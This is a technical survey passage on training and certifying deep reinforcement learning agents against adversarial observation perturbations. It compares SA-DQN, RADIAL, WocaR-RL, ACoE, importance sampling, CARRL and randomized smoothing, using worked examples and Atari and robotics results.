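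Suppose the targets for two actions are 10.5 and 10.4, training minimises the squared errors, and the hinge has a weight of 0.4. Even without perturbation, the total loss is lowest at estimates of 10.7 and 10.2. The overestimate of 0.2 then enters the targets of earlier states. If every state has such a near-tie, the overestimates build up to 0.2/(1 − 0.99) = 20.

Raising all values equally does not change the greedy action, but the hinge can also preserve a mistake. If the worse action's estimate is higher during training, the hinge helps keep it higher, and training can settle at 10.3 for the better action and 10.6 for the worse one. The agent then loses 0.1 each time it chooses the worse action.

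RADIAL's margin and weight both shrink as the gap shrinks. With the same targets, the same weight of 0.4 and overlapping intervals, the estimates settle at about 10.53 and 10.37. The wrong order cannot persist, because the loss pushes the estimates towards it less strongly than the targets pull them back. Without any perturbation, the overlap loss is zero and causes no distortion.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared the Q-values predicted by SA-DQN and RADIAL agents with the rewards that followed during an episode of Freeway. SA-DQN consistently overestimated its Q-values, and its bias was larger than RADIAL's. This result fits the example, though it comes from only one episode.

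SA-DQN performed well at the training budget, but often lost more reward than RADIAL-DQN at larger budgets. On Pong, SA-DQN scored 21.0 at 3/255 and −19.75 at 5/255, where RADIAL-DQN with the overlap loss still scored 21.0. On RoadRunner at 5/255, SA-DQN scored 3,350 and RADIAL-DQN scored 23,820. The margin may contribute to this difference, but the agents also used different bounding methods and trained for different lengths of time. RADIAL-DQN trained for 10.5 million steps, including its ordinary training, and SA-DQN for 6 million frames.

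A margin proportional to the gap can also be too large. Oikarinen and colleagues tried different coefficients. The default of 0.5 sets the margin to half the unperturbed gap.

| Margin coefficient | BankHeist, no attack | BankHeist, 5/255 | RoadRunner, no attack | RoadRunner, 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,347.5 | 1,113.5 | 20,385 | 11,220 |
| 0.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,182.5 | 44,495 | 23,820 |
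| 0.75 | 896 | 896 | 4,870 | 4,870 |
| 0.5, symmetric loss | 1,325 | 1,305 | 34,905 | 21,385 |

When two actions are equally uncertain, a coefficient of 0.5 limits each action's uncertainty to a quarter of the gap, and a coefficient of 0.75 limits it to an eighth. A coefficient of 1 would allow no uncertainty. At 0.75, the RoadRunner score falls from 44,495 to 4,870, and neither game's score changes under attack. Oikarinen and colleagues think the requirement was so strict that the agent resorted to a simple policy.

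That explanation doesn't account for the result with a coefficient of 0.25, which is easier to satisfy but still reduced the RoadRunner agent's unattacked score by more than half. Each setting has only one published set of scores, so chance differences between training runs may account for part of the gap. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried a coefficient of 0, which did not give enough robustness. They chose 0.5 for simplicity and did not tune it.

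The symmetric loss in the last row addresses exploratory moves. In the ordinary version, the loss is zero whenever the agent takes its lowest-valued action. The symmetric version adds a matching penalty for actions that are better than the one taken. The published formula for this penalty swaps the upper and lower limits, so as written it would penalise separation instead of overlap. The symmetric loss helped on BankHeist at 5/255 but lowered both RoadRunner scores. Late in training, these agents explore on only 1 to 5% of steps, so the ordinary version misses few states.

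### Searching for the worst perturbation or bounding it

The hinge and the KL penalty each contain a maximum over all allowed perturbations. As with CAR-DQN, training can estimate this maximum from below with a gradient search or from above with bounds on the network. In the small network from the earlier bounds example, the gap between the top two logits can fall as low as 0.8, so with c = 1 the exact hinge value is −0.8. A search can return −0.8 or lower. CROWN gives an upper bound of −0.7, and interval bound propagation gives −0.6 if it bounds the gap directly.

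Zhang and colleagues trained SA-DQN both ways and tested it with ten-step PGD at 1/255.

| Game | PGD in training, no attack | PGD in training, attacked | Relaxation in training, no attack | Relaxation in training, attacked | Certified with relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 23.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,245 | 1,006 | 1,235 | 1,232 | 98% |
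| RoadRunner | 34,032 | 20,402 | 44,638 | 44,732 | 48% |

On Pong, the two versions scored the same. The bounds certified none of the PGD-trained agents' actions in any of the four games, though this may reflect loose bounds rather than weak policies. On the other three games, the agents trained with relaxation lost almost no points under attack, while those trained with PGD lost between 19 and 40%. The only clear disadvantage of relaxation was on Freeway, where the unattacked score was 3.9 points lower.

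SA-PPO shows the opposite pattern on simulated robots. Zhang and colleagues attacked each agent in five ways and kept the lowest score. On Humanoid, that score was 884 for ordinary PPO, 4,690 for SA-PPO with relaxation and 6,074 for SA-PPO with a noisy gradient search. The search also did better than relaxation on Hopper and Walker2d. Training with a looser estimate can produce a stronger policy, and the better choice may depend on the task and the algorithm. These robots have continuous actions and at most a few hundred inputs, so the result may not carry over to Atari.

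The hinge loss also depends on how tight the relaxation is. Zhang and colleagues used CROWN-IBP bounds, which are tighter than those from plain interval bound propagation, because other researchers had found training with plain intervals unstable. When Oikarinen and colleagues trained SA-DQN with plain intervals, it scored 21.0 on Pong under attacks of size 1/255 but −20.65 at 5/255, and it scored 0 on BankHeist even without an attack.

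RADIAL trained well with the same intervals, even though its formula subtracts the limits of two separate scores instead of bounding their gap directly, which gives a looser bound. For the small network, read as a DQN, it computes an overlap of 1.2 − 1.4 + 0.5 = 0.3, although the gap never falls below 0.8 and would satisfy a margin of 0.5. RADIAL's weighting may explain why it still trained well. Wide intervals early in training make nearly every pair of actions overlap, and the hinge then pushes apart even actions of almost equal value, but RADIAL gives such pairs very little weight. The comparison covers only two games and does not isolate the cause.

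Plain intervals are also cheaper. Including ordinary training, RADIAL-DQN took 17 hours on Oikarinen and colleagues' hardware, compared with 35 for SA-DQN.

### The KL penalty with five actions

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* applies the KL penalty to a categorical policy. Four agents on an 8-by-8 grid must each reach a goal within 64 steps, and at each step an agent waits or moves up, down, left or right. All four use the same PPO policy. Each agent sees only the 5-by-5 block of cells around it, in three binary layers that mark obstacles, other agents and the direction of the goal.

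The training method, Adv-PPO, uses five gradient steps to search for the largest divergence within a budget of 0.15. It holds the probabilities at the true observation fixed, so the penalty moves the probabilities at the perturbed observation towards them. The penalty is off for the first 5% of training and grows to its full weight over the next 15%, which lets the policy learn the task first.

Adv-PPO also attacks about 30% of the training observations, penalises changes under random noise, and keeps the version of the policy that scores best under attack. The attacks come from a fixed, ordinary PPO policy. When the attacks came from the policy being trained, that policy soon became almost deterministic, with an entropy below 0.2, compared with 1.61 for five equally likely actions.

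The table shows the share of agents that reached their goals. The second and third rows summarise results across 21 settings of gradient attacks and sensor noise. The last two rows give results under PGD with five random starts.

| Test | Ordinary PPO | Adv-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.8% | 96.7% |
| Average over 21 attack and noise settings | 73.3% | 92.4% |
| Worst of the 21 settings | 2.5% | 59.2% |
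| PGD with five starts, ε = 0.20 | 72.5% | 79.2% |
| PGD with five starts, ε = 0.30 | 42.5% | 68.3% |

The rise from 2.5% to 59.2% is large, but it probably overstates the general gain. Ordinary PPO's worst result came from a one-step attack at a budget of 0.20. PGD at the same budget, with ten steps and five starts, left it at 72.5%, even though PGD's more thorough search should do more damage. Both attacks are designed only to change the action, not directly to keep the agent from its goal. PGD's random starts may also weaken it here by freeing a greedy agent that is stuck. The one-step attack perturbs the same view in the same way every time, so the agent stays stuck.

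Adv-PPO's advantage against PGD at 0.20 is 6.7 percentage points. Each test covers 30 episodes with four agents, so this is a difference of eight agents out of 120 and could be due to chance. The 25.8-point advantage at 0.30 is much too large to be due to chance.

The task also allows a simpler defence, which is to round each input to the nearest whole number. A budget of 0.30 can raise an empty cell only to 0.3 or lower an occupied one only to 0.7, so rounding would undo the attack completely. The study deliberately adds no processing between the sensor and the policy, so its results concern the network's own robustness.

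These results show that a categorical policy can train with the KL penalty and keep its ordinary performance, but not how much the penalty contributes. The study never trains Adv-PPO with only the penalty removed, and its Adv-PPO results come from a single training run.

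## Training on an estimate of the worst-case return

Penalties on changed actions work one state at a time. SA-DQN's hinge loss treats every changed action alike. RADIAL's overlap loss weights changes by Q-values, which estimate the return if no further attacks occur. Neither penalty trains an agent to avoid states where a later mistake would greatly reduce its return.

Suppose an agent at a fork can take a cliff path or an inland road. One step later, it must steer left or right, depending on which way its route bends. Steering correctly earns 10 on the cliff path and 9 on the road. Steering wrongly earns 0 on the cliff path and 8 on the road. Without an attack, the cliff path is better by 1. If an attacker can reverse the steering on either route but not the choice at the fork, the cliff path returns 0 and the road returns 8.

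A penalty on changed actions helps here only if training makes the steering stable. At the fork, the penalty preserves the agent's preference for the cliff path, which is the wrong choice under attack. The methods below instead estimate how attacks affect the return over many steps and train on that estimate.

### The worst-attack Bellman operator

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, describe a similar problem, with two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. Their method, WocaR-RL (short for "worst-case-aware robust RL"), begins with the set of actions that an attacker can make the agent take. For a policy π that picks a single action for each observation, this set is

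$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s) = \{\pi(\hat s) : \hat s \in B(s)\}$$

The worst-attack value, written Q with a bar below it, is the expected return of taking action a now and facing the most harmful attack from the next step onwards. It satisfies

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big]$$

This equation takes a minimum over the reachable actions, where ordinary Q-learning takes a maximum over all actions. Liang and colleagues call the right-hand side the worst-attack Bellman operator and prove that applying it repeatedly converges to the worst-attack value. As in Zhang and colleagues' equation for the worst-case return, each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At the fork, the worst-attack value is 0 for the cliff path and 8 for the road.

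For a greedy policy, the two equations describe the same worst case, but the new one requires a search over a few actions instead of an enormous number of images. It also needs no recorded attacks, because a stored transition supplies the state, action, reward and next state, and the current network determines which actions are reachable. Training can therefore reuse the replay buffer, whereas the learned adversary in ATLA has to collect its own experience.

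Bounds on the network's outputs determine the reachable set, which contains each action whose upper bound exceeds the lower bound of every other action. In the running example, only the first action is reachable at an uncertainty of ±0.3, and the second is also reachable at ±0.6. The set includes every action that a perturbation can cause, though loose bounds may add others. Adding actions can never raise the minimum, so the exact solution with this set is a lower bound on the greedy policy's worst-case return.

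WocaR-RL approximates that exact solution by training a neural network, the worst-attack critic, to predict the worst-attack value. The critic's estimates only approximate a bound, because the network's errors can push them above the true value. The policy also changes during training, so the estimates can be out of date. On two simulated robots, the estimates followed the same trend as the scores under a strong learned attack. However, reward normalisation put the two on different scales, so the comparison does not show that the estimates stay below the worst-case return.

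### How the DQN version uses the critic

WocaR-DQN trains three Q-networks. One learns ordinary Q-values, the critic learns worst-attack values, and a robust network chooses the actions. The target for the robust network mixes the other two:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big[(1-\omega)\,Q(s',a') + \omega\,\underline{Q}(s',a')\big]$$

The weight ω is 0 for the first 2 million steps and then rises to 0.5 over the next 4 million. The published formula swaps the two weights, which contradicts this schedule, but they are equal once ω reaches 0.5. The delay is sensible because bounds tend to be wide early in training. If every action appears reachable, the critic's values are computed as if the agent will always take the worst one, so they are little help in telling which action is safer.

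As published, this target misses an attack on the next decision, because the worst-attack value of a next action covers only attacks that begin after the agent takes that action. On the cliff path, correct steering is worth 10 by both measures, so, ignoring discounting, the target at the fork is 10 for the cliff path and 9 for the road, and the agent still chooses the cliff path. If the dangerous bend came one step later, the targets would be 5 and 8.5. Mixing the two values of the current action instead of the next one would also give 5 and 8.5 at the original fork. The PPO version does something close to this by adding the critic's weighted value for the sampled action to its advantage.

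WocaR-DQN also keeps SA-DQN's penalty on changed actions, because the agent can choose the road only if the attacker cannot switch its choice at the fork. It multiplies the penalty in each state by a weight, which it normalises during training:

$$w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Lin and colleagues use a similar gap between the best and worst actions to decide when to attack. In Pong, Liang and colleagues found the highest weight in a frame where the ball was close to the agent's paddle. But the weight uses ordinary Q-values, so it may not reflect danger that arises only under attack. At the fork, the weight is 1, although the choice there is worth 8 under attack.

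### Results on Atari

Liang and colleagues tested the DQN agents with ten-step PGD and with PA-AD, the learned adversary that picks a target action for the victim. They trained the PA-AD adversaries for 5 million frames.

| Game | Agent | No attack | PGD, 3/255 | PA-AD, 1/255 | PA-AD, 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 13.2 |
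| Pong | WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 19.7 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 20.1 | 9.5 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.1 | 33.2 | 18.5 | 10.8 |
| Freeway | WocaR-DQN | 31.2 | 31.4 | 24.9 | 12.3 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,245 | 1,176 | 1,054 | 489 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,178 | 1,176 | 1,035 | 508 |
| BankHeist | WocaR-DQN | 1,220 | 1,214 | 1,096 | 754 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 44,638 | 20,678 | 38,432 | 5,516 |
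| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,675 | 38,576 | 36,310 | 1,290 |
| RoadRunner | WocaR-DQN | 44,156 | 38,720 | 38,954 | 8,239 |

WocaR-DQN has the highest score under PA-AD in every game and at both budgets, and its score without an attack is close to the others'. At 3/255, PA-AD still reduces its score by 61% on Freeway and 81% on RoadRunner.

The comparison with RADIAL-DQN may overstate WocaR-DQN's advantage. Liang and colleagues retrained RADIAL-DQN in their own setup, and their version scored 1,178 on BankHeist without an attack, compared with 1,349.5 for the one Oikarinen and colleagues trained. Liang and colleagues also tested the parts of WocaR-RL separately only on simulated robots, so it is unclear how much the critic and the state weights each contribute to the gain on Atari.

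Training with WocaR took about 18 hours, compared with 17 for RADIAL-DQN and 35 for SA-DQN, each on 6 million frames. To compare WocaR with alternating training, Liang and colleagues used A2C, a synchronous variant of A3C, on the Atari game BankHeist. Under a PA-AD attack at 3/255, the WocaR agent scored 879 and the PA-ATLA agent, which had trained against a PA-AD adversary, scored 757. Without an attack, they scored 1,089 and 1,076.

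*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) also describes WocaR-RL as effective with DQN on tasks with discrete actions and many inputs. Its results on robots are less consistent. Andam and colleagues tested six robust training methods on three robots, and WocaR-RL's worst score was the lowest of the six on each robot. On HalfCheetah, its worst score was −89, while Liang and colleagues had reported 4,269 under their strongest attack. Andam and colleagues used many more attackers and a newer version of the simulator, so the results are not directly comparable.

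Andam and colleagues also found that the original code differs from the published method. It leaves out the state weights, and for robots it computes the reachable set at a fixed budget of 0.01, although the tests used budgets of 0.05 to 0.15. A set computed for a smaller budget can omit actions that the attacker can cause, and then even an exact solution would not be a lower bound.

### Reachable actions when the policy samples

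The reachable set makes sense for a greedy policy, but a softmax policy gives every action a positive probability at every observation. If the set includes every action the agent might sample, it contains all actions, even with a perturbation budget of zero.

Suppose the actions in the running example have worst-attack values of 10, 10 and 4. Without a perturbation at the current step, the sampling policy averages 9.46, because it takes the third action 9% of the time. The minimum over all three actions is 4, which would be the average if the agent always took the third.

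A threshold can exclude unlikely actions, but the estimate then depends heavily on the threshold chosen. When each logit is uncertain by 0.3, the three actions' highest possible probabilities are 0.784, 0.371 and 0.153. A threshold of 0.2 excludes the third action and gives a value of 10, which is more than the policy earns without a perturbation. A threshold of 0.1 includes it and gives 4 again. The attacker can raise the third action's probability to at most 0.153, so the correct value is 10 − 6 × 0.153 = 9.08.

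Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the set for the greedy version of the policy, which takes the most probable action. In this example the first action is certified, so the greedy value is 10. This value is correct for an agent that plays greedily but too high for one that samples its actions.

A sampling policy needs an average over actions, as in Zhang and colleagues' equation:

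$$\min_{\hat s' \in B(s')} \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid \hat s')\,\underline{Q}(s',a')$$

Limits on each action's probability give a lower bound on this average. The calculation starts each action at its lowest probability, then gives the remaining probability to the actions with the lowest values first, without exceeding any action's highest probability. In the example, this also gives 9.08. The calculation takes little compute when there are few actions, and it would extend the lower bound to sampling policies as long as the worst-attack values are exact.

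### Adversarial counterfactual error

WocaR-RL assumes that the agent will take the most harmful reachable action at every future step. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) argue in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* that this is too cautious. In their method, the agent forms a belief b, which gives the probability of each true state that could have produced its observation, and weights the states by these probabilities.

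Write V(s_o) for the return the agent would expect if its observation s_o were the true state and nobody attacked. Write U(b) for its expected return under attack, given its belief. The adversarial counterfactual error (ACoE) is the difference V(s_o) − U(b). Computing it directly is difficult, so Belaire and colleagues replace it with an accumulated difference in rewards:

$$\delta(s_o,b) = R(s_o,a) - R(b,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s_o',b')\big]$$

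Here R(b, a) is the average reward of action a over the states in the belief. Suppose the agent on the cliff path sees a bend to the left but assigns a 30% chance that the path bends right. Steering left earns 10 if the observation is true and 7 on average under the belief, so the error is 3. On the road, the same belief gives an error of 9 − 8.7 = 0.3. Subtracting these errors from the ordinary values leaves 7 for the cliff path and 8.7 for the road, so the agent takes the road.

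A theorem limits the difference between the two quantities:

$$\big|\,\text{ACoE} - \delta(s_o,b)\,\big| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,K\,\Xi$$

K is the highest state value. Ξ is the largest total variation distance between the next state expected from s_o without an attack and the next observation expected under the belief and the attack. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, K can be 100 and the limit can reach 9,900 Ξ. Since V and U differ by at most 100, the theorem is informative only if Ξ is below about 0.01. In Atari, total variation distance treats two frames that differ in one pixel as entirely different outcomes, so Ξ may well be 1. Belaire and colleagues recognise this weakness and prove a second limit, which is small if both the value function and the next state change smoothly with the current state.

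The theorems do not bound the worst-case return, because U depends on a particular attacker and a correct belief. An exact belief requires the attacker's strategy and the environment's transition probabilities. Belaire and colleagues therefore sample possible true states within ε of the observation and weight them in one of two ways. A2B gives more weight to states where the policy would act very differently, since those would have been attractive to attack. A3B runs a 50-step PGD attack from each sampled state and computes

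$$z(s) = \frac{D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)}{D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)}, \qquad b(s) \propto e^{z(s)}$$

where ν(s) is the perturbation that PGD found. A ratio near 1 means that the actual observation changes the policy about as much as the best attack from s would have done. If PGD finds the best attack, z lies between 0 and 1, so no state can receive more than 2.72 times the weight of another.

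The DQN version trains a second network to predict δ and picks the action with the highest value of Q − λδ, where λ sets how much the error counts. Andam and colleagues point out that this version also needs a model of the rewards in neighbouring states, which the agent never visited. It learns an approximation based on an estimated belief and does not guarantee the return.

The reasoning suits a car with an inaccurate GPS better than Atari. Small perturbations do not hide the true state of an Atari game, so the correct difference in reward is zero, and any difference the networks learn would reflect their own sensitivity to small changes. Penalising that difference might still help, but not because the true state is uncertain.

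Belaire and colleagues tested DQN agents on two Atari games and PPO agents on two driving tasks from the Highway simulator, which by default offers five discrete manoeuvres. Each score is an average over five trained policies. The MAD attack maximises the change in action probabilities.

| Task | Attack | RADIAL | WocaR-RL | ACoE with A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | none | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
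| Pong | MAD | 11.0 | 18.7 | 20.8 |
| Pong | PGD | 21.0 | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | none | 33.2 | 31.2 | 33.2 |
| Freeway | MAD | 29.0 | 19.8 | 31.0 |
| Freeway | PGD | 24.0 | 28.1 | 31.1 |
| Highway driving | none | 28.6 | 21.5 | 23.8 |
| Highway driving | MAD | 2.4 | 6.2 | 23.2 |
| Highway driving | PGD | 15.0 | 6.2 | 22.6 |
| Merging | none | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Merging | MAD | 11.3 | 12.0 | 14.9 |
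| Merging | PGD | 11.0 | 11.7 | 14.9 |

ACoE matches or beats both alternatives under every attack, with the largest gains in highway driving. In that environment, however, it scores lower than RADIAL without an attack, and its score under PGD varies widely, with a standard deviation of 14.1.

The Atari comparison needs some caution. The stated budgets are 0.1 for PGD and 0.15 for MAD. If these apply to Atari pixels, they equal about 25 and 38 grey levels, so the scores are not comparable with those at 1/255 or 3/255. WocaR-RL's Freeway score under MAD also matches, down to its standard deviation, the score Liang and colleagues reported for a different attack at 3/255, so it may come from their results instead of a new test. The main results against PA-AD, which plans ahead, cover only robots with continuous actions.

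Andam and colleagues left ACoE out of their 2026 comparison because it had not converged after 2 million training steps on their continuous-control tasks. Belaire and colleagues had reported strong results for ACoE on four robots, including the three that Andam and colleagues used for their main tests. The failure suggests the method is hard to reproduce or sensitive to its settings, but it doesn't contradict the results with discrete actions.

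### Reweighting ordinary trajectories

Adversarial importance sampling, which Andam and colleagues proposed in September 2026, needs no extra networks or extra play. Importance sampling estimates how one policy would perform from trajectories that another policy produced, giving more weight to those that the first policy would produce more often. Here the first policy is meant to represent the agent under attack.

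Andam and colleagues write the method out for continuous actions. For a categorical policy, it can use RADIAL's worst-case probabilities π̂, which take an action's lowest possible probability if its advantage is positive and its highest otherwise. With N recorded trajectories of T steps, the weights and the estimated return are

$$\rho_t(\tau) = \prod_{k=0}^{t} \frac{\hat\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k \mid s_k)}, \qquad \hat J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho_{T-1}(\tau_i)\,R(\tau_i)$$

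In the running example, with logits uncertain by 0.3, suppose the first action has a positive advantage and the third a negative one. A trajectory that takes the first action twice gets a weight of (0.522/0.665)² = 0.61, and one that takes the third action twice gets (0.153/0.090)² = 2.9. Because the ratios multiply, the estimate accounts for repeated mistakes.

Training adds one of three losses to PPO's ordinary loss. The first maximises the estimated worst-case return Ĵ, the second minimises the squared difference between Ĵ and the ordinary return J, and the third, max(0, J − Ĵ), penalises Ĵ only when it falls below J.

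### Is the estimate unbiased?

Andam and colleagues claim that the method gives "unbiased (or consistent)" estimates of worst-case performance. An unbiased estimate is correct on average, and a consistent one approaches the correct value as the data grow. The standard proofs require the target policy's probabilities to sum to 1 in every state. RADIAL's worst-case probabilities don't always sum to 1, and in the running example they summed to 1.046.

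In a one-step task whose three actions earn 11, 10 and 10, the ordinary return is 10.67, and the worst perturbation lowers it to 10.52. The average of Ĵ is 11 × 0.522 + 10 × 0.371 + 10 × 0.153 = 10.98, which is higher than the return without an attack. The loss that penalises only a shortfall would therefore be zero and would not train the agent to be more robust. Andam and colleagues attribute such cases to exploration early in training, but here the cause is that the probabilities sum to 1.046 instead of 1.

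The error compounds with each step. If every state were like this one, the average weight after 100 steps would be about 87 instead of 1. If the second action also had a positive advantage, the probabilities would sum to 0.825, and the average weight after 100 steps would be about five billionths.

Andam and colleagues also use weighted estimators, which divide by the sum of the weights. In the one-step task, this estimate approaches 10.50, close to the true worst case. But over several steps, the division gives extra influence to trajectories through states where the probabilities have a larger sum. In an environment with chance events, the result may not equal the return of any policy.

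A separate error remains even when the probabilities sum to 1, because the method takes the signs of the advantages from ordinary play. Suppose an agent that samples its actions takes the cliff path with probability 0.6, which an attacker can move to between 0.5 and 0.7. It steers correctly with probability 0.9, which the attacker can lower to 0.7. In ordinary play, the cliff path is worth 9 and the road 8.9, so the cliff path has a positive advantage and the method assigns it the lowest probability, 0.5. An attacker would instead raise that probability to 0.7, because steering errors cost more on the cliff. The method therefore estimates a worst-case return of 7.85, but the true value is 7.51.

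The estimate is therefore not a bound on the worst-case return. It is approximated from samples, without the additional network that WocaR-RL and ACoE use for their estimates.

Andam and colleagues keep the weights manageable by raising the budget gradually, limiting extreme weights and computing the estimate over short windows of each trajectory. Limiting the weights adds bias, and if the weights restart in each window, the estimate no longer accounts for earlier attacks.

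All the experiments use simulated robots with continuous actions. In the main tests, adversarial importance sampling had the highest worst score of the six methods on all three robots: 4,111 on HalfCheetah, 1,569 on Hopper and 2,155 on Walker2d. On Hopper, it scored 2,600 without an attack, below the other methods' 3,106 to 3,555. With a batch size close to that of the other methods, it took about 1.4 times as long to train as ordinary PPO, compared with 2.1 times for WocaR-RL. Nobody has yet reported results for the categorical form.

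## Guarantees from robust action selection, random smoothing and Lipschitz networks

WocaR-RL's worst-case values are learned estimates, so they can be too high. Bounds computed from a network's weights hold for every allowed perturbation, but the methods so far use them only to train a network or to test whether an action is certified, and the agent must still choose an action when one fails that test.

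### Taking the action with the highest guaranteed value

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the limits to make the choice itself. Their method, CARRL, adds a step to a trained DQN and leaves its weights alone. If an attacker can move the observation by at most ε, the true state lies within ε of what the agent sees. CARRL computes a lower limit on each action's Q-value over all states in that range and takes the action with the highest limit:

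$$a_{\text{CARRL}} = \arg\max_a \underline{Q}(\hat s, a), \qquad \underline{Q}(\hat s, a) \le \min_{s \in B(\hat s)} Q(s, a)$$

Suppose the DQN values the first action at 8 and the second at 6.5, but across the possible true states the first action's value ranges from 4 to 10 and the second's from 6 to 7. A greedy agent takes the first action, while CARRL takes the second because its lowest possible value is higher.

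The same limits also certify how much value this caution can lose. The best action in the true state is worth at most 10 and the chosen one at least 6, so the choice loses at most 4. In general, the certificate is the highest upper limit of any action minus the lower limit of the chosen one. It can be pessimistic. When an action is certified, CARRL always chooses it and loses nothing, but the formula still gives the width of that action's interval as a possible loss.

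These are limits on the network's Q-values. They apply to the return only if the network has learned the optimal Q-values, which Everett and colleagues assume. Even then, the figure of 4 covers a single decision. If every decision can lose 4, the total loss at γ = 0.99 can reach 4/(1 − 0.99) = 400.

CARRL computes its limits with Fast-Lin, a linear relaxation similar to CROWN, and allows a separate budget for each input. A robot may know its goal exactly but another vehicle's position only roughly, so using the same budget for both would make the robot too cautious. CARRL increased the time per decision from 0.24 to 0.68 milliseconds with one small network and from 0.30 to 1.85 milliseconds with another. A slower method with tighter limits chose the same action as CARRL in more than 99% of steps when the budget was below 0.1.

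The main test was a simulated vehicle that chooses among 11 changes of heading. It earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.25 for hitting another moving agent. The attacker shifts the other agent's apparent position. Collisions became rarer as CARRL allowed for more uncertainty. The average reward under strong attacks rose until this allowance reached about 0.1, but dropped sharply beyond about 0.2. At 2.0, the vehicle ran away from the other agent and never reached its goal, even when its observations were unperturbed. Everett and colleagues attribute this partly to loose limits and partly to evasive moves that take the vehicle into positions the network rarely saw in training.

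On cart-pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps, an attack of size 0.075 cut the DQN's score from 200 to 105. CARRL with an allowance of 0.1 brought it back to 200. Here too, larger allowances eventually lowered the score. Both tests used one-step gradient attacks designed to mislead the ordinary DQN, and an attacker who knew about CARRL might do better.

In the Pong test, the attacker moves the ball down by up to seven pixels instead of changing grey levels. This can hide the true state because the altered frame looks genuine. CARRL evaluates every possible ball position and picks the action with the best worst case, which tends to put the paddle in the middle of the range. It did best when the perturbation size it assumed roughly matched the attacker's. But it considered only positions above the observed ball, so it used prior knowledge of the attack's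 direction.

Everett and colleagues also suggest using CARRL on the logits of a categorical policy. This is harder to justify, because adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves the policy unchanged but can change CARRL's choice. Suppose the observation fits two states. The first action's logits are 3 and 0, and the second's are 1 and 1, so CARRL takes the second action. Subtracting 3 from both logits in the first state gives 0 and 0 for the first action and −2 and 1 for the second. The probabilities don't change, but CARRL now takes the first action. Q-values don't have this problem, because training ties them to actual returns.

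### Certifying a vote among noisy copies

Interval methods compute bounds on a network's outputs that get looser with depth, so for a large network they may be too loose to certify anything. Randomized smoothing doesn't need access to the weights. The agent makes many copies of its observation, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every pixel of each copy, and runs the network on all of them. It then either averages the Q-values or, as in *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024), counts one vote per copy for the action with the highest Q-value.

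The noise spreads the copies over a cloud around the observation. A small perturbation shifts this cloud slightly, and the shifted cloud mostly overlaps the old one, so the shares of the vote can't change much. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that a noisy copy favours the leading action and the runner-up, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A perturbation of ℓ2 length r can lower Φ⁻¹(p₁) by at most r/σ. The worst case is a network that favours the leading action on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation. The same perturbation can raise Φ⁻¹(p₂) by at most r/σ, so the leading action keeps its lead as long as r is below the certified radius

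$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big]$$

With σ = 0.1 and vote shares of 90%, 8% and 2%, the radius is 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.41) = 0.134.

The agent can only estimate the probabilities from the votes it has counted. With 100 copies and 95% confidence in each limit, Sun and colleagues subtract 0.122 from the leader's share and add 0.122 to the runner-up's, which reduces the radius in the example to 0.080. Even a unanimous vote then certifies a radius of only 0.116. The confidence level applies to each step separately, so some certificates in a long episode may be wrong.

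The radius is an ℓ2 distance, and the usual Atari budget is large on that scale. Changing each of the 84 by 84 pixels in one frame by 1/255 gives a perturbation of length 84/255 = 0.329. With two actions and σ = 0.1, the guarantee covers this perturbation only if the favoured action has a probability of at least about 0.9995. Confirming that by sampling takes about 6,000 noisy copies of the observation, all leading to the favoured action, even with an exact binomial calculation. For a stack of four frames, the length is 0.659, and the other action's probability has to be below about two in a hundred billion.

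More noise lowers the required probability, to about 0.906 for the four-frame stack at σ = 0.5. But that noise has a standard deviation of 127 grey levels, and the agent would have to play with it added to its observations.

CROP (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) averages the Q-values instead. The formula for its radius is similar but also depends on the lowest and highest values the network can output, which CROP estimates from sampled play. In an example from Sun and colleagues with averages of 3 and −3, σ = 0.1 and 100 copies, narrowing the Q-value range from [−10, 10] to [−3.5, 3.5] raises the radius from 0.007 to 0.086. If play never reaches the most extreme values, the estimated range is too narrow and CROP certifies too large a radius. Voting avoids this problem because each vote counts as 0 or 1.

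### From one action to the whole episode

When each action is certified separately, an attacker can perturb every observation by up to its own certified radius without changing any action. If every radius in an episode is at least 0.1, for example, perturbing each observation by 0.1 leaves the return the same. A single uncertified step removes this guarantee, since the agent may then reach states that the defender never examined.

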